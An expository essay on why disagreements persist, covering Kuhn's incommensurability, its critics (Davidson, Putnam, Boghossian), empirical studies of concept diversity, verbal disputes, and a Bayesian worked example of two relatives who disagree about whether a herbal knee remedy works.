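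Suppose a follower of Ptolemy added the Copernican category to his vocabulary under a new name, such as "sun-circler". Mars would then be both a planet and a sun-circler, although neither kind includes the other. Kuhn's no-overlap principle forbids this because scientists use kind terms to state laws. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an object in two overlapping kinds would fall under two sets of laws, and people would have conflicting expectations about it. A follower of Ptolemy also could not simply deny the Copernican statement "planets travel around the sun". The sun is a planet in his vocabulary, so the statement implies that the sun travels around itself.

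Some gaps between vocabularies do not violate Kuhn's principle. Rissman, Liu and Lupyan (2023), in *Gaps in the Lexicon Restrict Communication*, point out that English "seafood" covers fish and shellfish, while the closest Spanish word, *mariscos*, leaves out fish. Such gaps can make communication harder. But because all *mariscos* are seafood, a Spanish speaker could add the wider category without changing the existing ones.

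Kuhn also did not require people who share a vocabulary to have identical ideas. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he compares them to people with different maps of the United States. The maps may give Chicago different coordinates, but everyone will find the same city as long as the maps show the correct relative distances.

By this standard, "works" in the remedy dispute is merely ambiguous. It is not a kind term, and the overlap between Helen's sense and Martin's is harmless, since an antibiotic can work in both senses. Either of them could learn the other's sense in a minute and use a longer phrase to avoid confusion.

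"Healthy" may be harder, because whether a person counts as healthy depends partly on which diseases we recognise, and disease names are kind terms. Ludwik Fleck, a bacteriologist whose 1935 book influenced Kuhn, thought that an older concept of disease had become incommensurable with a newer one. Suppose Martin's herbalist diagnoses him with "a damp knee". The herbalist gives this diagnosis to some, but not all, of the patients Helen's doctor would diagnose with osteoarthritis, and to some, but not all, of those the doctor would diagnose with gout. The two classifications cut across each other, as Ptolemy's and Copernicus's do. A trial that recruited only patients with osteoarthritis would not have tested the remedy on the people the herbalist meant it for. But Helen could ask the herbalist to pick out the damp knees and then look for a trial on those patients, so even here the difference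 need not end the argument.

### Concepts that people wrongly think they share

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to measure how often ordinary people differ in this way, which neither the invented case of Helen and Martin nor the history of astronomy can show. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and gave each of them one target word, either one of ten animals or one of ten American politicians. Each person then saw all 36 possible pairs of the other nine animals or politicians and chose the member of each pair that was more like the target. Someone given "finch", for example, had to say whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Every question appeared twice, and each time the person also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with the answer.

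People gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases, so they were not just guessing. To count the concepts behind each word, the researchers used a statistical model that groups people with similar answers. The model starts out biased towards few groups. Before it uses the answers, the hundredth person has only a 1 in 100 chance of starting a new group, and is otherwise more likely to join a large group than a small one. The model adds a group only when answers differ by more than people's own inconsistency would explain.

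With about 100 people per word, Marti and colleagues found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. They then estimated that there are 5 to 50 groups in the wider population, using a method from ecology for estimating how many species a survey has missed. Depending on the word, the chance that two randomly chosen people had the same concept was 14 to 70 per cent for an animal and 13 to 33 per cent for a politician.

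Participants mostly did not know this. On all but the least controversial questions, they expected about two-thirds of other people to agree with them whatever the true figure was, even when almost nobody agreed.

In a second experiment, 1,000 other people judged whether adjectives such as "smart" applied to the same animals and politicians. The experiment found similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone thought seals were slippery and had no feathers, but people were divided over whether they were graceful.

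These results support the part of premise 3 about meaning, but they do not show incommensurability in Kuhn's sense. The 55 per cent of participants who thought a seal is more like a penguin than a whale still know that a seal is not a penguin. The categories themselves have not changed, even if people organise them differently. Some of the differences may not be about meaning. Participants agreed that Donald Trump was rich but disagreed about whether he was interesting, which looks more like a difference of opinion about Trump than about what "Trump" means.

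In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) distinguish divergence from misalignment. People diverge when they judge something differently, and they are misaligned when they represent it differently. Either can occur without the other. Early supporters of Ptolemy and Copernicus predicted similar positions for the planets in the sky, although their pictures of the solar system were very different. A hidden difference in concepts therefore need not lead to a dispute.

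In an older survey, people drew the boundaries of a category in different places. Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad asked Americans how they had understood a government survey question about whether they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. Duan and Lupyan (2023) summarise the answers in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*. About half had thought only of puffs they inhaled, while the rest had included every puff. Some counted a cigarette after a single puff, and others only if they had finished it. Two people with the same history could therefore have given opposite answers. The difference was easy to miss, but an interviewer could easily remove it by explaining what counts.

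Duan and Lupyan also tested whether differences in meaning hinder communication. They found that some people judge similarity mainly by category and match a train with a motorcycle, while others give more weight to association and match it with a platform. Then they asked 48 people to write three one-word clues for each of 20 words, and 154 others to guess the words. Guessers did somewhat better when they organised words similarly to the clue writer. But the effect barely reached statistical significance, and it appeared with only one of the two measures they used. The guessers also could not ask what a clue meant, which is how people usually clear up a misunderstanding.

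People differ over clear cases as well as borderline ones. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues tested this with cartoon faces in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (2025). One group adjusted the faces until they looked happy, sad or ambiguous, and 684 other people rated them. The raters disagreed more about the ambiguous faces when judging whether the emotion was positive or negative, but they disagreed more about the clearly happy faces when rating how happy each face was. In the second case, they may have been disagreeing about how happy a face looked, and not about whether it was happy.

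Moral and political disputes often involve words such as "fairness" and "freedom", whose meanings probably vary more than those of "penguin". Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wang and Bi that found especially large differences over abstract words. In Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest Words*, the neuroscientist Kris De Meyer says that people can settle a disagreement about a concrete word by pointing at the thing, but that this gets harder with more abstract words. But people may be used to coping with varied meanings. According to *Centroid analysis*, a study by Johns of 500 Reddit users' writing found that word meanings differed not only between users but also within one user's posts on different topics.

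### If the meanings differ, do the parties disagree?

If two people mean different things by a word, they may not actually disagree, which is a problem for the paradigm model. The National Communication Association gives the example of Elaine, who thought that the presenter of a children's television programme was flirting with his audience. By "flirting" she meant playful, nonsexual banter. A friend who thinks flirting is sexual might object strongly, but they could both be right about the presenter. Their dispute is verbal: it depends only on their different uses of a word, and it should end once they notice this.

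The objection is a dilemma. If Helen and Martin mean different things by "works", then "it works" and "it does not work" can both be true. They then have only a word to argue about, and the model has no genuine disagreement to explain. If they do contradict each other, they must mean the same thing by "works", or nearly the same thing. They then have some common ground from which to argue, and differences of meaning do not explain their disagreement.

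Two people can share enough meaning to contradict each other and still lack a way to settle their disagreement. For example, they may agree on what it would take for a remedy to work but disagree about which evidence would show that it does. Their disagreement then persists because they have different standards of evidence, not because they mean different things.

### Davidson and Putnam

The American philosopher Donald Davidson attacked a more basic assumption, that people could have radically different concepts at all. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, was arguing against the belief that people organise experience through systems of concepts, or conceptual schemes, which may differ so much that people with one cannot express what people with another think. His argument can be set out in five steps:

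1. A conceptual scheme goes with a language. People who speak different languages can share a scheme if their languages translate into each other, so two schemes differ only where translation fails.
2. If translation fails completely, we need some other reason to think that the other side has a language. Philosophers usually say that its sentences organise the world or fit experience.
3. Neither idea helps. To organise a closet is to arrange the things in it, so a language that organises the world must pick out things in it, and we could recognise this only if we picked out many of the same things. For sentences to fit all possible experience is just for them to be true. A different scheme would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable".
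4. We do not understand what truth is in a language apart from translation. The standard test of a theory of truth, from the logician Alfred Tarski, is that it gives results such as "*Schnee ist weiss* is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of that sentence translates the first. We therefore have no grip on the idea of a true language that we could never translate.
5. If translation fails only in part, we have to interpret the rest by assuming that the speakers are right about most things. Where they seem to differ from us, no evidence can force us to say that they have different concepts instead of different beliefs.

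Davidson illustrates the last step with a sailing boat. A ketch goes by, and your companion admires it but calls it a "yawl". Ketches and yawls differ in where the smaller mast stands. Your companion may have misjudged its position, but if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can work this out only because you assume that he sees a boat, knows what a mast is, and is trying to tell you something. Davidson called this assumption charity and thought that anyone who wants to understand another person has to make it.

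Step 4 is the easiest to doubt. The philosopher Thomas Nagel asked us to imagine people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. There would be truths they could not express or understand, and they would be wrong to conclude that no such truths existed. Likewise, there may be truths that some other possible minds could understand but adults cannot. But this gives the paradigm model little support, since relatives who argue about a remedy or private schools can translate almost everything they say to each other.

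Step 5 is more damaging, because it applies even to people who mostly understand each other. If nothing settles whether Martin has an unusual concept of a remedy that works or unusual beliefs about remedies, then pointing to his concepts doesn't explain his beliefs, and may only describe the same difference again. The study of animals and politicians has the same problem, because someone's answer about Trump could reflect either their concepts or their beliefs.

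In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam argued that if earlier scientists' terms really had no equivalents in ours, we could not interpret those scientists, or even treat them as people who were saying something. He called it "totally incoherent" for historians to say that Galileo's ideas are incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length. Davidson had made the same complaint more gently when he wrote that Kuhn was brilliant at describing life before a revolution in the language we speak after it.

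Putnam thought the historians had confused concepts with conceptions. We can translate a seventeenth-century word as "temperature" while recognising that the people who used it had very different beliefs about temperature. In that case we share the concept with them but have a different conception of it.

### Kuhn's replies

One of Kuhn's replies was to narrow his thesis in his later work, making incommensurability local. He accepted that two vocabularies must overlap a great deal, since otherwise nobody could learn one from the other. Davidson also allowed that translation can fail locally when most of it succeeds. They are closer on this point than their reputations suggest, and most of Davidson's argument applies only to Kuhn's broad 1962 claim about different worlds.

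Kuhn's other reply, developed in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1982), was that his critics had confused translating a language with learning it. To translate a sentence, we need to find one in our own language that means the same. To learn the language, we need only work out how its speakers use their words, as a child does with no other language to translate into. A historian who explains "dephlogisticated air" first teaches us what chemists meant by "phlogiston", then uses the word. On Kuhn's view, Putnam's historian is not contradicting himself, because he is teaching us some of Galileo's language rather than translating it into ours.

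The philosopher Philip Kitcher thought that we could translate Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" differently in different sentences. Priestley was talking about oxygen when he said that a mouse could breathe dephlogisticated air, but the phrase referred to nothing when he said that it was air without phlogiston, because there is no phlogiston. Kuhn replied that this kind of translation preserves what Priestley was referring to but loses his reason for using one phrase throughout, so his argument would read as a series of unconnected statements.

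Kuhn seems right about this, although what Kitcher saves is enough for many purposes, including comparing the two chemists' predictions about the mouse. Mizrahi adds in *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis* that a term's reference can change without making two theories incommensurable, so Kuhn needs more than examples of such changes to show incommensurability.

But these replies weaken the paradigm model even if they succeed as a defence of Kuhn. He held that someone with enough imagination and effort can understand anything that a speaker of another language can say. People who do this become bilingual, and have to keep track of which vocabulary they are using, because the same sentence may mean different things in each, and evidence that it is true in one may not be evidence that it is true in the other. This takes time and leads to mistakes, which helps explain why an argument goes badly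 at first, but not why it continues after each side has learned what the other means.

### Arguments over which concept to use

The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell offered another way out of the dilemma in a 2013 paper, *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*. They argued that people who use a word differently can still have a real disagreement about how they ought to use it. Suppose one person says that waterboarding is torture and another says that it is not. The first uses "torture" for any severe suffering inflicted to get information. The second uses it only when the suffering is comparable to that of organ failure or death. Each may be right, given what they mean. But they still have reason to argue, because laws forbid torture and most people condemn it, so what the word covers will influence what interrogators may do.

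Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation. The idea fits many political disputes, including those over who counts as a refugee or what counts as marriage. It also fits Helen and Martin, if they are really arguing about what a remedy should have to do before people spend money on it. However, the parties would often reject this description. People who argue about waterboarding usually think they are talking about waterboarding, not about a word.

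Even if Plunkett and Sundell are right, differences in meaning do not explain why such disputes last. The two people in the example could each write down the other's definition and keep disagreeing, because they want interrogators to follow different rules.

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers suggested banning the disputed word and asking whether the parties can still find a disagreement that was part of the original dispute. If they cannot, the dispute was probably verbal. If Elaine and her friend agreed about what the presenter had said and what he intended, they would have nothing left to argue about once they stopped saying "flirting".

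The remedy dispute passes the test, because Helen and Martin still disagree when they avoid the word "works". They can agree that both groups in the trial improved and that Martin's knee got better. But Helen thinks his knee would probably have got better without the remedy, and Martin thinks it would not, though they understand the question in the same way.

MacIntyre's dispute about economic justice also passes Chalmers's test. If we ban "justice", one side will still say that the government should abolish private schools, and the other that it should not. We could ban "should" as well, but the parties might then have no way to state what they disagree about. Chalmers thought that a few concepts, perhaps including the moral "ought", might be too basic to replace with simpler ones. His test can take us no further when a dispute reaches such a concept, but this does not show that the parties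 mean different things by "should". They seem to be giving opposite answers to the question of what to do.

Differences of meaning can keep a dispute going for as long as nobody notices them. This may happen often, since people greatly overestimate how many others share their concepts and so have little reason to ask what someone means. It is most likely between people who rarely talk at length, or who argue in public with opponents they never meet. None of these studies followed real disputes, so we do not know how many would end if the parties defined their terms. Relatives who have argued for a year have had plenty of chances to discover that they use a word differently. Even if Helen and Martin could each explain what the other means by "works", she could still think that his knee would have recovered without the remedy, and he could still doubt that her trial is evidence about his knee.

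## Different standards of evidence

Helen and Martin can agree about what "works" means and what happened in her trial, and still disagree about what the trial proves. Kuhn thought scientists could get stuck in a similar way. Two views are methodologically incommensurable when the two sides have no shared standards that settle which view is better. Standards can differ without making the views incommensurable. If Helen wanted a trial of 1,000 patients and Martin would accept 200, a trial of 1,000 would satisfy both. The views are incommensurable only if each side's standards favour its own view and the two sides share no further standard that could settle the dispute.

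One of Kuhn's examples is the reception of Newton's mechanics. Newton gave a law for the attraction between bodies but did not explain what causes it. Followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any theory of motion to explain this, so many rejected Newton's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn thought physicists who accepted the theory came to regard the question as illegitimate, until general relativity answered it.

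If ordinary disputes were like this, premise 4 of the paradigm model would be secure. But Kuhn later described scientists' standards differently.

### Shared values, different weights

Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, listed five features of a good theory and said that scientists on both sides of a revolution look for them:

- Accuracy: what follows from the theory agrees with observations and experiments.
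- Consistency: the theory does not contradict itself or other accepted theories about related matters.
- Scope: it explains much more than the facts its inventor had in mind.
- Simplicity: it brings order to facts that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads scientists to new phenomena, or to unnoticed relations between known ones.

Scientists who share these values can still choose different theories, because the values are imprecise and often conflict. Copernicus's theory was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, since the physics of the time relied on a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. Simplicity favoured Copernicus, but only in one sense. To explain the general pattern of the motions, such as why planets sometimes seem to move backwards,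 his theory needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy's needed two. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work with either theory. Kepler and Galileo cared a great deal about the first kind of simplicity, but ease of calculation mattered more to working astronomers.

The philosopher Markus Seidel argues that Kuhn gave two incompatible accounts of rational disagreement. The account based on methodological incommensurability starts with scientists who disagree and tries to show how they can all be rational, since each follows the standards of their own paradigm. The account based on weighing starts with rational scientists with the same values and tries to show how they can still disagree. Scientists in any one dispute cannot both share the relevant standards and lack them.

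Seidel thinks the incommensurability account fails to explain rational disagreement, partly because Kuhn combined it with semantic incommensurability, which makes it unclear whether the two sides contradict each other at all. He accepts that the weighing account allows for rational disagreement, but finds Kuhn's argument for it unconvincing. He suggests starting instead from the fallibility of justification, meaning that people can have good reasons for a belief and still be wrong.

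Kuhn could reply that he later stopped including differences in methods and standards under incommensurability. On this later version, people who disagree have quite a lot in common to argue from. But most of the writers who extended his ideas to morals and politics adopted the 1962 version.

The weighing account also has problems. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects that calling accuracy a value suggests scientists are free to choose it or not, since we usually think two people can hold opposite values without either being mistaken. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, objects that Kuhn's values lack an epistemological grounding. He wants methods that reliably lead to the truth, though he grants that scientists would still need judgement to decide how much each matters in a given case. Ernan McMullin thinks Kuhn's really radical doubts were about whether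 the theories scientists choose are close to the truth, not about whether scientists choose them rationally.

Voting theory raises another problem. Suppose three theories rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on simplicity, and C, A, B on scope. A then beats B on two of the three values, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so a majority vote among the values produces no winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* reports that the philosopher Samir Okasha used Arrow's theorem to argue that shared values cannot determine theory choice at all. Scientists may escape this result if they can say how much simpler one theory is, and not just that it is simpler. But they then have to decide how much accuracy they would give up for that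 much simplicity, and Kuhn expected them to disagree about this.

### Helen, Martin and two trials

In the earlier odds calculation, the dispute could continue only because Martin doubted that the trial could answer his question. We can put numbers on his doubt to see how much difference it makes.

Bayes' rule combines a person's prior with two likelihoods, the probabilities of getting the new evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. The result is a posterior, the probability the person should give to the claim afterwards:

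posterior = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*),

where *p* is the prior that the remedy works, *a* is the likelihood of the result if it works, and *b* is the likelihood if it does not.

Helen's prior is 0.2 and Martin's is 0.8. A trial then finds no effect. Helen thinks the trial was well designed, so she gives this result a probability of only 0.2 if the remedy works, and 0.9 if it does not. Martin thinks the trial was unsuitable, because it recruited anyone with knee pain and not the patients a herbalist would have chosen. He gives the result a probability of 0.85 if the remedy works and 0.9 if it does not. Their posteriors are

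Helen: (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 0.05

Martin: (0.8 × 0.85) / (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.68 / 0.86 ≈ 0.79

Both have followed the same rule, and the result has driven them further apart.

Now suppose Helen and Martin plan a second trial together. A herbalist picks the patients, and a doctor randomly decides who gets the placebo. Before anyone knows the result, Helen and Martin agree that the trial would find no effect with probability 0.2 if the remedy works and 0.9 if it does not. The second trial also finds no effect.

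| | Helen | Martin | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the trials | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| After the first trial | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| After the second trial | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Martin now thinks the remedy is slightly more likely to be useless than not. If a third trial of the same kind also found no effect, his probability that the remedy works would fall to about 0.16. Their different priors sustained the disagreement for a while, but it grew because Martin doubted the first trial.

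The second trial brings their probabilities closer together, but Martin's odds that the remedy works are still 68 times Helen's, as they were after the first. The gap in probability shrinks because both probabilities approach zero, where even a large ratio between their odds makes little practical difference. If Martin had started out certain, with a prior of exactly 1, no trial could have changed his mind.

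Helen can also use the numbers to check whether Martin is being fair. If the first trial had found an effect, his own likelihoods would have allowed him to raise his confidence in the remedy only from 0.80 to 0.86. If he would have announced instead that science had vindicated the remedy, then he does not really think the trial was unsuitable and is just protecting a conclusion.

The example assumes that the two trials are independent, meaning that once we know whether the remedy works, the result of one tells us nothing about the result of the other. It also assumes that both people mean the same thing by "works", follow Bayes' rule, and stick to the likelihoods they gave in advance. Its most important assumption is that there is a trial they can both accept. If their standards were incommensurable, no such trial would exist, so the example does not refute Kuhn's stronger thesis. But it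 does show that the thesis requires that no test could satisfy both sides, which is hard to believe about a knee remedy. This is much easier to believe about MacIntyre's dispute over private schools, since the two sides could agree about every effect of abolishing the schools and still disagree about whether it would be just.

### Disagreement about a trial with shared standards

In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon thought that Bayes' rule could reconcile Kuhn with philosophers who wanted a formal logic of science. Kuhn had asked whether all rational scientists use the same procedure to calculate how probable a theory is. Salmon replied that they could all use the same procedure and still get different answers, because they put different numbers into it.

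He then tried to fit Kuhn's values into the formula. Simplicity and consistency mainly affect the prior, because they help scientists judge whether a theory is the kind that tends to succeed. Fruitfulness affects it too, although a surprising prediction that comes true also counts as new evidence. But scope concerns how informative a theory is, not how likely it is to be true.

On this reading, scientists who weigh simplicity differently have different priors, and enough evidence will make the difference negligible. But Salmon points out that this happens only if they agree about the likelihoods. He also says that he sets incommensurability aside and assumes that both sides have the same background knowledge. Martin disputes the first trial on exactly these points, so Salmon's account fits the second trial better than the first.

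Salmon explains what people can do when their theory seems to make the evidence improbable. If the earth goes round the sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly during the year, but the best observers of the sixteenth century could not detect any shift. Copernicans answered that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible. That would explain why no one had detected it, but the Copernicans then had to defend the enormous distances, which most people at the time found implausible.

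Martin has done the same thing. Suppose he and Helen agree that a suitable trial would miss a working remedy with probability 0.2, and an unsuitable trial with probability 0.9. His overall figure of 0.85 then means that, if the remedy works, he is about 93 per cent sure the trial was unsuitable. Helen's figure of 0.2 means she is certain it was suitable. They could therefore agree on every standard of evidence and differ only on the factual question of whether the patients in the trial were like the ones herbalists treat. Someone who knew only that they drew different conclusions from the trial might wrongly infer that their basic standards differed.

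Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when such differences can lead people's beliefs to move in opposite directions. They imagine two doctors who disagree about which of two diseases a patient has. A test shows high cholesterol, and each doctor becomes more confident in their own diagnosis. This can be rational if high cholesterol is a sign of the first disease in patients with low blood sugar, and of the second in patients with high blood sugar. The doctors may agree on this and differ only in whether they expect this patient's blood sugar to be low or high.

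Jern and colleagues proved that polarization cannot happen if background beliefs affect the evidence only through the disputed hypothesis. It can happen when another factor, such as blood sugar, also affects what people observe. By their definition, Helen and Martin did not polarize after the first trial, because both became less confident in the remedy, although Martin's confidence barely fell. He would have become more confident if he had believed that drug companies rig trials against remedies that work, since a negative result would then have counted slightly in the remedy's favour.

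People do reason somewhat like this. In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated an experiment by Jern's team with 314 American adults. The participants read about a patient who had one of four invented diseases, which belonged to two types. Half of them saw a graph that made one type more likely, and the other half saw a graph that made the other type more likely. In one version of the task, they then saw two conflicting test results that should have made everyone more confident in the type they already favoured. A perfect reasoner's confidence would have risen from 65 to 83 per cent. In this version, 45 per cent of participants became more confident, compared with 31 per cent in a control group, but the average change in confidence was about the same in both groups. So the participants polarized less than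 they rationally should have. However, people have little reason to care about invented diseases, so the result may not carry over to subjects they argue about.

The Bayesian defence of polarization is also limited, because a standard Bayesian can never expect to become more confident on average. Before the first trial, Martin thinks there is an 86 per cent chance that it will find no effect, which would lower his confidence in the remedy to 0.79, and a 14 per cent chance that it will find one, which would raise it to 0.86. The weighted average is 0.80, where he started. As Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization*, if Martin can predict that another year of reading will make him surer of the remedy, then on standard assumptions he is being irrational, whatever his background beliefs. Dorst argues that such predictable shifts can still be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning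 that the rational response to it is not obvious. Much of the evidence in moral and political arguments is probably ambiguous.

### Galileo and Bellarmine

When philosophers want a real example of a clash between basic standards, they often choose the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, a leading theologian in Rome, over whether the earth moves. In 1979, the American philosopher Richard Rorty presented it as a clash between Kuhnian paradigms. He thought the two men had different ideas of what could count as evidence about the planets, and that nothing available at the time could have decided between those ideas.

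Paul Boghossian rejected this in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). His argument, which Kusch, in *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism*, sets out in detail, goes roughly as follows:

1. Bellarmine's standards were fundamentally different from Galileo's only if they included a basic principle that Galileo did not accept. The obvious candidate is Revelation, the principle that we have good reason to believe certain things, including things about the heavens, if the Bible says them.
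2. Suppose that Revelation was basic for Bellarmine. He would then have let it overrule observation about how the heavens are arranged, while trusting his eyes about whether the sky was cloudy. He would have had no good reason for drawing the line there, so his standards would have been incoherent.
3. Suppose instead that he accepted Revelation because he thought there was ordinary evidence that the Bible is the word of God. In that case, he had the same basic standards as Galileo, and the two could have argued about whether the evidence was any good.
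4. Either way, Bellarmine does not give us a coherent set of standards that is fundamentally different from Galileo's.

Seidel similarly argued that people who trust the Bible and people who trust the best physics books are both trusting books that suitable experts consider reliable. Kusch replied that sharing a principle so general doesn't show that two people think alike. The principle also wouldn't help settle the dispute, since Galileo and Bellarmine would have disagreed about which experts were suitable.

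More importantly, the history is wrong. Galileo accepted Revelation too. According to Kusch, he and Bellarmine both thought that if someone demonstrated a claim about nature, the Church should reinterpret any biblical passage that seemed to contradict it. They also agreed that the Bible should decide questions that reason could never settle, such as Galileo's example of whether the stars are alive. They disagreed about claims that had not yet been demonstrated but might be one day. Bellarmine thought the literal meaning of the Bible should stand in the meantime, whereas Galileo wanted the Church to wait. Galileo put the motion of the earth among these claims, but Bellarmine probably thought nobody could ever demonstrate it.

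Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021), in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo*, explain why Galileo's and Bellarmine's positions were both reasonable. Bellarmine had looked through a telescope and consulted the Jesuit astronomers in Rome. Galileo's best evidence was that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the moon, so it must circle the sun. But the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had proposed that the planets circle the sun while the sun circles a stationary earth, and his model predicted the same phases. Galileo expected further discoveries to settle the matter, and treated the steady progress of astronomy as a reason to believe Copernicus. Bellarmine relied on a rule from the Council of Trent that required Catholics to follow the Church Fathers wherever they agreed about the meaning of the Bible. Galileo accused his opponents of begging the question, an accusation Bellarmine could also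 have made against him.

Vanrie and Van Dyck conclude that Galileo and Bellarmine held the same principles but had different ways of deciding which should take priority in a new situation. They consider these ways equally rational, and deny that there is any absolute fact about whose was better. The history supports this account of the disagreement better than it supports the claim that the two ways were equally rational. Each man could defend his position without contradicting himself, but this does not show that their defences were equally good.

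Galileo and Bellarmine mostly applied shared standards differently, although the rule about undemonstrated claims was important enough that one could reasonably call it a standard in its own right. Kusch thinks that they had different systems of belief overall, and finds it hard to imagine an argument by which either could have convinced the other. But they agreed that a demonstration would oblige the Church to reinterpret the Bible, so they had at least described what would settle the question, even though they lacked the evidence to settle it. Salmon thinks that Tycho's system was clearly the best available until Newton, and astronomers did not detect the yearly shift of the stars until the nineteenth century. Authority as well as argument determined how the dispute went, since the Church suspended Copernicus's book in 1616 until it was corrected.

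Kinzel and Kusch (2017), in *De-idealizing Disagreement, Rethinking Relativism*, think that mistakes like Boghossian's are typical of the debate. Philosophers focus on the scientist and the religious believer and leave out nearly everything else that mattered, such as the politics of the papal court and the rivalries between religious orders. They also treat a disagreement as a fixed state in which one person accepts a principle and the other rejects it. Kinzel and Kusch want philosophers to study disagreement as an activity in which people answer each other and change their arguments.

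Late in 1661, the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens removed the air bubbles from some water, filled a tube with it, and stood the tube upside down in a dish inside his air pump. When he pumped out the air, the water should have fallen, but it stayed up. Robert Boyle in England could not reproduce this and blamed Huygens's pump. Huygens thought that only a good pump could produce the effect, and blamed Boyle's. They agreed that a pump must meet the highest standards, but each used his own result to decide which pumps did. This looks like the kind of circle that Kuhn described. About eighteen months later, Huygens went to London and produced the effect in front of Boyle, who then accepted it but treated it as a curiosity that someone would eventually explain.

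Kinzel and Kusch conclude that principles have no definite content until people apply them to particular cases. That may go too far, since the two men understood the demand for a good pump well enough to argue about it. But Kinzel and Kusch are right that describing a dispute at a single moment can make it look more hopeless than it is. The example of Helen and Martin is open to the same criticism, because their likelihoods stay fixed. Real relatives would argue about whether the first trial was suitable, and one might change their mind.

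### Can the same evidence support two opinions?

The disagreement between Bellarmine and Galileo raises the question of whether two people can have exactly the same evidence, reach opposite conclusions, and both be rational. They cannot, according to a principle called uniqueness, which the philosopher Roger White stated in 2005. Under this principle, any body of evidence supports just one rational attitude to any given claim. Permissivists think the evidence sometimes permits more than one.

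One argument for uniqueness is that it would be odd to reject it when thinking about one's own opinions. If Martin decides that the evidence allows him to believe in the remedy and equally allows Helen not to, he cannot say that he believes in it because the evidence favours it over her view. He might as well have tossed a coin. Supporters of uniqueness can also argue that people who seem to disagree rationally usually have different evidence. Martin felt his knee get better, and Helen only heard about it. Their priors may sum up years of such experiences, and if they could somehow pool all of them, there might be only one reasonable prior left.

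Permissivists doubt this, because evidence can only change a prior that someone already has, and it is not clear what would determine the first one. Salmon suggested that a prior should estimate how often hypotheses of the same kind have succeeded. But Martin's remedy is a herbal medicine, a treatment for knee pain and something people have used for generations, and each of these kinds may have a different success rate. Scientists use judgement to choose between them, and Salmon thought this judgement comes from experience too rich to spell out. Kinzel and Kusch likewise think that good reasons can support contradictory judgements in the same situation.

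A permissivist can also answer the point about the coin by saying that Martin did not pick his opinion at random. He reached it by standards he thinks are likely to lead to the truth, though he cannot prove this to someone who does not share them. A supporter of uniqueness will then ask why he trusts his standards over Helen's, which restarts the argument.

Permissivism seems right about small differences. It is hard to believe that Martin's evidence requires a probability of exactly 0.79 rather than 0.78. It is much less plausible that he could reasonably stay at 0.8 after several negative trials that he had accepted in advance as fair. How much reasonable disagreement the evidence allows probably depends on how much evidence there is and how far people can agree beforehand about what it would show.

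The paradigm model could be true even if permissivism is false. On this model, disputes persist even when nobody is stupid or arguing in bad faith, and intelligent, honest people can misjudge evidence. If uniqueness is true, at least one of two people who disagree on the same evidence has made a mistake, but each may have good reason to think the other person made it.

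## Different readings of the same facts

Kuhn held that scientists in rival paradigms see different things when they look at the same object. Premise 3 of the paradigm model extends this idea to ordinary disputes, in which people usually assume they are arguing about the same evidence. If he was right, Helen and Martin could read the same trial report and come away with different facts.

### Seeing, noticing and interpreting

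Kuhn's fullest example is a heavy stone swinging on a chain. Followers of Aristotle believed that a heavy body moves by its own nature towards a lower resting place, so to them the stone was falling with difficulty. Galileo saw a pendulum, a body that comes close to repeating the same motion for ever. An Aristotelian would have measured the stone's weight, the height it started from and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo measured weight, radius, angle and time per swing, and he could have derived his laws only from measurements of this kind. Kuhn admits that the example may be fanciful, because the Aristotelians left no discussions of swinging stones.

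There are at least three ways to understand the claim that they saw different things:

- Perception: the stone looked different to them, as one drawing can look like a duck or a rabbit.
- Attention: it looked the same, but Galileo noticed how long each swing took, and the Aristotelian noticed where the stone stopped.
- Interpretation: they saw and noticed the same things but drew different conclusions.

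The difference matters to anyone trying to end a dispute. If Martin has simply forgotten his bad week in March, Helen can remind him of it. If he remembers it but blames the weather, she can argue with him. If his knee really feels different to him because he believes in the remedy, she can't settle the dispute by reminding him or arguing with him.

Kuhn argued that scientists in different paradigms collect different data, so a change of paradigm can't be only a change of interpretation, which needs fixed data to work on. He compared a scientist who adopts a new paradigm to someone wearing goggles that turn everything upside down. The wearer is disoriented at first, but after a while the whole scene flips and looks normal again.

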